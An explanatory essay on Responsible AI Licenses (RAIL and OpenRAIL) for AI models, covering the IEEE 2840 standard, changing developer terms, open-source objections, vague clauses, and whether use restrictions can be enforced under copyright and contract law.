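The follow-up reports a large overlap between the licenses, measured by the share of two-word sequences that two licenses have in common. Most licenses share at least 10% with at least one other, which is a low threshold. BigScience, Meta and Google all restrict harassment, but BigScience does so in a few words, Meta adds threats and bullying, and Google includes it in a wider ban on content that may harm people. The three clauses have a similar purpose, but a lawyer would have to read each one separately.

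### The IEEE standard

The engineering association IEEE had been working on the problem for longer. AI Standards Hub's *Standard For Responsible AI Licensing* (2024) dates the start of the project to September 2019. The IEEE Standards Association (2024) approved the standard, IEEE 2840, on November 12, 2024, and the 19-page document appeared in May 2025.

According to IEEE's summary (2025), the standard specifies what a license can cover, what kind of clauses it must contain, and how licensors should define a derivative work. Licensors may add further clauses. The standard recommends but doesn't require putting "RAIL" in the license's name, followed by letters for applications, models and source code. The list omits D, for data, although it was part of the RAIL Initiative's own naming scheme.

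The standard can make licenses similar in structure, but it doesn't prescribe their wording, so two compliant licenses could define harassment or medical advice differently. The generator, with its library of ready-made clauses, comes closer to the uniform text that McDuff and colleagues wanted.

Contractor's role in the standard is less clear than his role in the studies. In 2022 he co-wrote a RAIL Initiative post saying that the group was working with IEEE on a standard for developers. The post connects his group to the project but doesn't show that he drafted any of the text.

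### Developers who changed their terms

Developers can choose new terms with each release, and several have done so. McDuff and colleagues write that Stable Diffusion, for example, began with use restrictions, switched to an open-source license and then went back to a RAIL license.

The license texts don't support this. When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2 in November 2022, it put the code under an open-source MIT license but the weights under a revised OpenRAIL, as The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* reported at the time. ScanCode LicenseDB's *BigScience Open RAIL-M2 License* preserves the text, dated November 24, 2022. The next major version, SDXL 1.0, came out in July 2023 under the same kind of license, the *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License*. The researchers may have mistaken the code's license for the model's.

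Stability AI later moved from an OpenRAIL to narrower terms that gave people less freedom to use its models commercially. In December 2023, it introduced a license for noncommercial research that ruled out any production use and made a separate acceptable-use policy binding. Its later Community License grants revocable rights in the section on research and noncommercial use, whereas the original Stable Diffusion license had called its copyright grant irrevocable. The European Open Source AI Index's *Stable Diffusion* page lists the Community License for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, released in October 2024.

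The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model with behavioral-use clauses but put R1, its reasoning model of early 2025, under the MIT license, which has none. The Allen Institute for AI first released Dolma, a collection of training text, under a license with use restrictions and later switched to an open data license. According to McDuff and colleagues, that change made it possible to release OLMo, a family of models trained on Dolma, under Apache 2.0.

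As of May 2025, other large developers were divided over use restrictions. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma had them, as did models from the Chinese companies Tencent and MiniMax. Llama 2's license wasn't an OpenRAIL, because it required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get a further license from Meta. Alibaba's Qwen, Mistral's models and Microsoft's Phi were available under open-source licenses without use restrictions. IBM, where Contractor has worked, offered Granite under the same kind of license. Microsoft asks Phi users to obey the law and take care in high-risk settings, but these requests aren't license terms. McDuff and colleagues think developers hesitate to include use restrictions partly because the clauses aren't standardized and no court has tested them.

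## Objections from open-source advocates and lawyers, and the replies

### Whether a restricted model is open

An OpenRAIL limits what people may do with a model, so it can't be an open-source license, and its promoters agree. McDuff and colleagues, including Contractor, call it "obvious" that use restrictions contradict the four freedoms of free software. People still dispute whether this makes the licenses wrong, and whether their name should contain "Open".

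The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which Stallman founded, considers RAIL licenses nonfree and unethical, as its licensing manager wrote in an April 2026 post. The blogger wxie (2026), in *RAIL*, summarizes part of the argument as the claim that any license denying users their freedom is nonfree and unethical by definition. That part will persuade only people who already accept the definition.

The post also makes a better argument, which Slashdot (2026) quoted at length in *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses are Unethical*. RAIL licenses don't require developers to release what people need to control their own computing, such as the complete training inputs, training settings and source code. A company could keep all of these secret, attach a list of forbidden harms to its model, and market the result as responsible. This is a fair complaint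 about the word "responsible", but Apache 2.0 and the MIT license don't require anyone to release training data or source code either, and the FSF accepts both as free licenses. A developer can also publish all of these materials and still restrict how the model is used.

A commenter on Slashdot replied that the FSF itself has long favored licenses that restrict conduct it considers harmful. The GPL stops a company from distributing modified software while withholding the source code. But the GPL's conditions mostly concern how people pass software on and are meant to protect the next user's freedom, while a RAIL license also governs what someone does with a model on their own computer.

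The Open Source Initiative was more willing to discuss the idea and invited Contractor, McDuff, Jenny Lee of the RAIL Initiative and the lawyer Luis Villa to a webinar on whether OpenRAILs should count as open-source AI licenses. According to the summary in its *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*, some people oppose diluting the term "open source" and argue that models with use restrictions need another name, such as "responsible source".

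The organization later published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, which keeps the four freedoms. McDuff and colleagues say it began this work partly because use restrictions were spreading. To meet the definition, they say, a developer must release the weights, the code for training and evaluating the model, and, where possible, the training data, with exceptions for cases such as personal information. Very few models qualify, and most models under Apache or MIT licenses are only "open-weight", a term McDuff and colleagues use here only for models without restrictions.

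This helps OpenRAIL's defenders less than it might seem. The developer of an Apache-licensed model could meet the definition by publishing the missing data and code, but an OpenRAIL model with the same disclosures would still fail because of its use restrictions.

The RAIL founders' main reply is that their licenses are a separate category that nobody has to use. McDuff and colleagues write that the names RAIL and OpenRAIL are meant to distinguish these licenses from open-source ones, and that use restrictions should be optional for developers. That is a good answer to the charge that the licenses take freedom away, at least when the developer would otherwise have withheld the model. Stable Diffusion's license, for example, gave the public access to weights previously available only to approved researchers. But the reply is a poor defense of the word "open", because programmers had spent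 over two decades learning what it meant in "open source". The name "responsible source" would have caused less confusion.

### Combining RAIL-licensed work with other software

Contractor and colleagues concede that nobody can put a RAIL license on code they received under version 3 of the GPL. Anyone who passes such code on must pass on the same freedoms, so they can't add, for example, a ban on surveillance. If they try, recipients can remove the ban. In a statement in Slashdot's *The FSF Condemns Unauthorized Derivatives of GNU Licenses*, the FSF pointed out that in 2007 it gave users the right to delete such additions. It was objecting to the Commons Clause, a ban on selling software that some companies had attached to GNU licenses, but a ban on harmful uses would be an added restriction too. The rule still matters in practice, and the Software Freedom Conservancy's *AGPLv3§7¶4 Empowers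 Users to Thwart Badgeware* (2026) discusses the corresponding clause of the AGPL in connection with software that carries advertising users can't remove.

The conflict is a bigger problem for source code than for weights. Training a model with a GPL-licensed program doesn't normally put a copy of that program in the weights, so a developer can license the two separately. BigScience similarly left BLOOM's code on its open-source terms and restricted only the model. But nearly half of the licenses people made with the RAIL Initiative's generator covered source code, and those developers need to know where all of their code came from. Apache 2.0 is easier to work with because it lets people release derivatives under new terms.

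A product may also combine several models, each with its own restrictions. SonarSource, which sells tools for checking code, says RAIL licenses make legal matters more complex for businesses and advises them to audit every component, including datasets and weights. Contractor and colleagues reply that software companies' lawyers already review open-source licenses and would have to review RAIL licenses the same way.

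Software can do some of this work. McDuff and colleagues note that Hugging Face already lists license categories in machine-readable form, which is how they counted the licenses. The texts themselves are harder to analyze in bulk because developers save them as plain text, Markdown or Word documents, often named only "LICENSE". Better scanners could fix that and show a hospital, for example, that its product contains three models with use restrictions, but a lawyer would still have to decide whether sorting patients by urgency counts as medical advice under each license.

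Restrictions can also disadvantage the licensor. Contractor and colleagues cite research showing that permissive licenses attract more contributions from other developers, and that people may abandon a project with a restrictive license for a competing one. They call adoption perhaps the most significant challenge for their proposal.

### Vague and overbroad clauses

BLOOM's license forbids anyone to generate or disseminate content "without expressly and intelligibly disclaiming that the text is machine generated." BigScience meant to prevent deception, but the clause also covered a technology for evading censorship. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a discussion that the user yjernite opened on Hugging Face for BigScience, a researcher objected that the clause threatened the whole field of linguistic steganography, which hides messages in ordinary-looking text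 so that a censor doesn't suspect they exist. Many people in the field use language models to produce natural variations of a sentence, and the choice of variation encodes the message. Disclosing that a machine wrote the text would give the censor a reason to look more closely.

The researcher admitted that existing systems were only demonstrations with no practical use, and that the clause would be a threat only if it were widely adopted. Researchers could probably continue laboratory work, since they can label their test sentences without harming anyone, but the clause would rule out using the tool for its real purpose. BigScience thanked the researcher and promised to discuss it with other members.

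BigScience advises asking the licensor for permission in such cases. That suits a company with one product and a legal department, but much less so a censorship-evasion tool, whose many users have good reason not to identify themselves. The licensor could authorize the tool as a whole, but its makers would need permission from the licensor of every model they wanted to support.

Other clauses are too vague for people to know what they forbid. Leigh Dodds's *Behavioural use licensing won't fix the negative impacts of AI* (2022) asks who gets to define "untrustworthy information" in the sample clause on propaganda, and what would count as a countermeasure. Contractor and his co-authors had criticized the JSON license's "Good, not Evil" for a similar reason, and their clause is only somewhat more specific. Dodds adds that poor wording might discourage beneficial uses.

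A vague clause isn't necessarily void, since courts interpret unclear contracts all the time. Mitchell's *Ethics Licenses* lists a post whose title is a question about where to find the rule that makes vague license terms "legal no-ops". Vagueness causes trouble before any dispute reaches court, when a cautious company avoids a harmless use because its lawyers can't rule out a breach, while a reckless one goes ahead.

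Standard wording, the other remedy that Contractor and his co-authors propose, would help with unclear terms only indirectly. An unclear sentence is still unclear if a hundred licenses contain it. But if a court interpreted that sentence once, everyone who used it would have guidance, which can't happen when each company writes its own version.

### Who may enforce the restrictions

The OpenRAIL-M requires anyone who passes a model on to include the use restrictions in their own agreement "as an enforceable provision by You." According to Mitchell, this could mean that the person passing the model on must be able to enforce the restrictions, or only that they must include them. On the second reading, the license doesn't specify who may enforce the restrictions.

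Mitchell imagines that BigScience releases a model, a company improves it, and someone uses the company's version to harass him online. He doesn't know whether he or BigScience could sue the harasser, or whether BigScience could sue the company for doing nothing. By default, the parties to a contract can enforce it and the owner of a copyright can sue for infringement, but the victim of the harassment is usually neither a party nor the owner.

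Such a victim might still have a claim as an "intended third-party beneficiary", a person the contract was meant to protect. When Mitchell wrote in January 2023, the Software Freedom Conservancy was suing the television maker Vizio on a similar theory. It argued that, as a buyer of the televisions, it could enforce the GPL's requirement to share source code without waiting for the programmers to sue.

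Mitchell says a stronger license could expressly let people harmed by misuse enforce the restrictions. It could also require companies to enforce them against their own users and to report suspected violations to the original developer. Because the OpenRAIL-M does none of this, he calls it "more acknowledgment than battle cry." Muñoz Ferrandis holds that nobody has a duty to enforce the license. That explains why a company needn't sue, but it leaves the harassed person without a clear claim. A sentence or two in the license could give victims the right to enforce it, but that might scare off many companies, which could then face lawsuits from strangers.

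### Whether there is anything to license

Even a clearer license can grant only the permissions that the licensor has the power to give, as Contractor and colleagues acknowledge. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue that developers may have very little to grant, because model weights and outputs are "largely not copyrightable" under US law. Copyright protects expression, not procedures, and the weights can be seen as a purely functional set of instructions for turning inputs into outputs.

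Contractor had replied to such doubts by pointing out that they also apply to open-source licenses for models. Henderson and Lemley agree that those licenses are at risk too. Developers who use RAIL licenses have more to lose, however. If no one holds copyright in the weights, the developer of an MIT-licensed model loses little more than the right to insist on a copyright notice, since users could already do what they liked with the model. The developer of a RAIL-licensed model loses copyright as one of the two legal grounds for the restrictions, and it is the one that applies to people who never agreed to the license.

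If someone removes the license from a model and posts the weights on another website, a developer with a valid copyright could sue anyone who copies them from there. Without a copyright, the developer needs a contract, and a person who downloads the weights from the second website has probably never agreed to one. This is a serious problem for the pass-on requirement. Henderson and Lemley write that terms of service can bind at most the people who deal with the company.

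Even a person who agreed to the terms may have a defense. In the United States, contracts fall under state law, and federal copyright law overrides (preempts) some state-law claims that would recreate copyright under another name. Courts in some parts of the country won't enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright leaves free. This defense is weaker against restrictions on harmful use, because a promise not to harass people isn't mainly about copying. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building a competing model to fare worse, and such bans may also violate antitrust law. They still think many RAIL-type restrictions on open-weight models are probably unenforceable, and that laws against computer intrusion and breaking digital locks would be of limited help to licensors.

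As of 2025, they knew of no developer who had sued to enforce its responsible-use terms. Companies had taken smaller steps. OpenAI banned the account of a developer who had used its model to imitate the presidential candidate Dean Phillips. Meta sent copyright takedown requests to websites that hosted its Llama model without permission, and gave up as copies spread and people contested the requests.

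Licensors had not sued even in some obvious test cases. People had widely used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people without their consent, which Henderson and Lemley say the licenses of such image generators almost always prohibit. They don't think cost can fully explain the lack of lawsuits, since some of the licensors are among the largest companies in the world and lawyers might take the worst cases for free. That argument is weaker for the academics and small teams who release many RAIL-licensed models. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that offered such images, but the suit relied on California's business law and not on anyone's license.

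Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to forbid. Legislators can also combine a statute with a license. California's AI Transparency Act requires some AI companies to make their licensees keep a hidden marker in generated content. If a company learns that a licensee has disabled the marker, it must revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. This duty to stop comes from the statute itself, so it shouldn't depend on whether copyright covers the weights. That probably makes the statute a more secure basis for a use restriction than a license alone, though Henderson and Lemley treat the act as an example of lawmakers putting too much trust in license terms.

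### Deterrence without lawsuits

The drafters never expected many lawsuits. BigScience says the restrictions deter misuse even when nobody is enforcing them, because enforcement remains possible. It admits, though, that their presence alone may not be enough. Mitchell agrees that a credible threat can work surprisingly well, at least on people who read the terms and could be found and held to account.

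The threat's credibility depends partly on the legal questions that Henderson and Lemley raise. While the law is unsettled, a company's lawyers may well advise it to comply, since being the test case is expensive. If a developer sued and lost because a court ruled that weights have no copyright, much of that caution would quickly disappear. Licensors who benefit from the uncertainty therefore have a reason not to bring such a case.

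A threat also works only if someone notices violations, and the tools for this were still "severely lacking" in 2025. Besides code scanning, McDuff and colleagues describe two methods that open-source developers already use, manual review and community reports. Reports are more promising for use restrictions, since someone harassed or wrongly refused insurance by a system may know what it was used for. McDuff and colleagues suggest public complaint channels modeled on the Open Source Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. But the person may not know which model the system uses, and so can't tell whose license to invoke. McDuff and colleagues warn that cynicism about the licenses may grow without better tools.

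Henderson and Lemley want developers to rely more on technical safeguards and less on contracts. This is sensible advice for online services, although they found that models would give medical, financial and legal advice that their providers' terms restricted. The advice is less useful for open-weight models. They cite research in which removing three percent of a model's weights stripped out its safety training, and they say no method can reliably prevent harmful changes once the weights are public.

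### Who sets the rules, and what licenses can't fix

Even a license that everyone agreed was valid would fail to address some harms. Dodds points out that people may discover a new harmful use after a model's release. The developer can prohibit it in the next version of the license, but anyone who already has the model can keep using it under the old terms. By the time a developer notices a violation, most of the damage may be done, and withdrawing permission doesn't repair it. A court might award damages, but these would normally go to the licensor, not the person the misuse hurt.

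Researchers may not be free to choose a RAIL license, because their university may own the work and funders and journals often push for standard open licenses. Dodds calls licenses "at best, a sticking plaster" and would regulate powerful general-purpose models more like medicines or pesticides, with supervised trials before wide release. Licenses for particular users and applications could follow once people understood the effects. Contractor and his co-authors also wanted legislation, so the disagreement is largely about what to do first.

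Others doubt the licenses do much even as a stopgap. The Open Source Initiative's *On the emerging landscape of open AI* reports that John Weitzmann of Wikimedia considers use restrictions ineffective, and asks whether giving up the most permissive licenses is worth it.

Muñoz Ferrandis defends the licenses on different grounds, as social institutions through which a community learns how to behave. Many programmers know that they are expected to share their improvements to GPL-licensed code, and most respect this without thinking about the license's exact legal terms. He expects AI developers to come to treat use restrictions the same way as they pass them on. This fits the initiative's early aims. According to the summary of the Open Source Initiative webinar, the founders were reacting to events such as the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy exploited Facebook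 users' data, and hoped to establish norms within their own field.

Henderson and Lemley's objections apply least to this defense, because norms could work without copyright or courts. Some evidence suggests that the idea has spread. McDuff and colleagues report that PEReN, a French government center that advises on digital regulation, prefers models that are highly open but whose license "does not allow unethical usage." But the evidence mostly concerns what developers and officials write in licenses and guidance, and it doesn't show whether anyone has given up a harmful project because of a clause.

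Private developers have written most of the norms, and some companies have used their terms for purposes other than preventing harm. Henderson and Lemley describe how the image company Midjourney threatened to "come find You and collect that money" from users whose copyright infringement cost it money. At the time, researchers were testing whether such models reproduced protected works, and Midjourney removed the threat after researchers complained. Its terms weren't a RAIL license, but they show why Henderson and Lemley partly welcome doubts about whether such terms can be enforced. If a court gave developers more power to stop harassment, it could also give them more power over their critics and competitors.

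Contractor and colleagues also acknowledge that licenses may entrench existing power, because anyone who rejects the terms loses the benefits of the model. They reply that restrictions at least make a developer's view of acceptable use explicit. Choosing an unrestricted license is also a private decision, since people monitored by a surveillance system have no more say in an MIT license than in a RAIL.

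Muñoz Ferrandis says the aim is to decentralize control, not to standardize values. The licenses spread the power to enforce the rules much more evenly than the power to write them. A company that builds on BLOOM may add restrictions but not remove any, so the list BigScience drew up in 2022 remains the minimum for every model derived from BLOOM.
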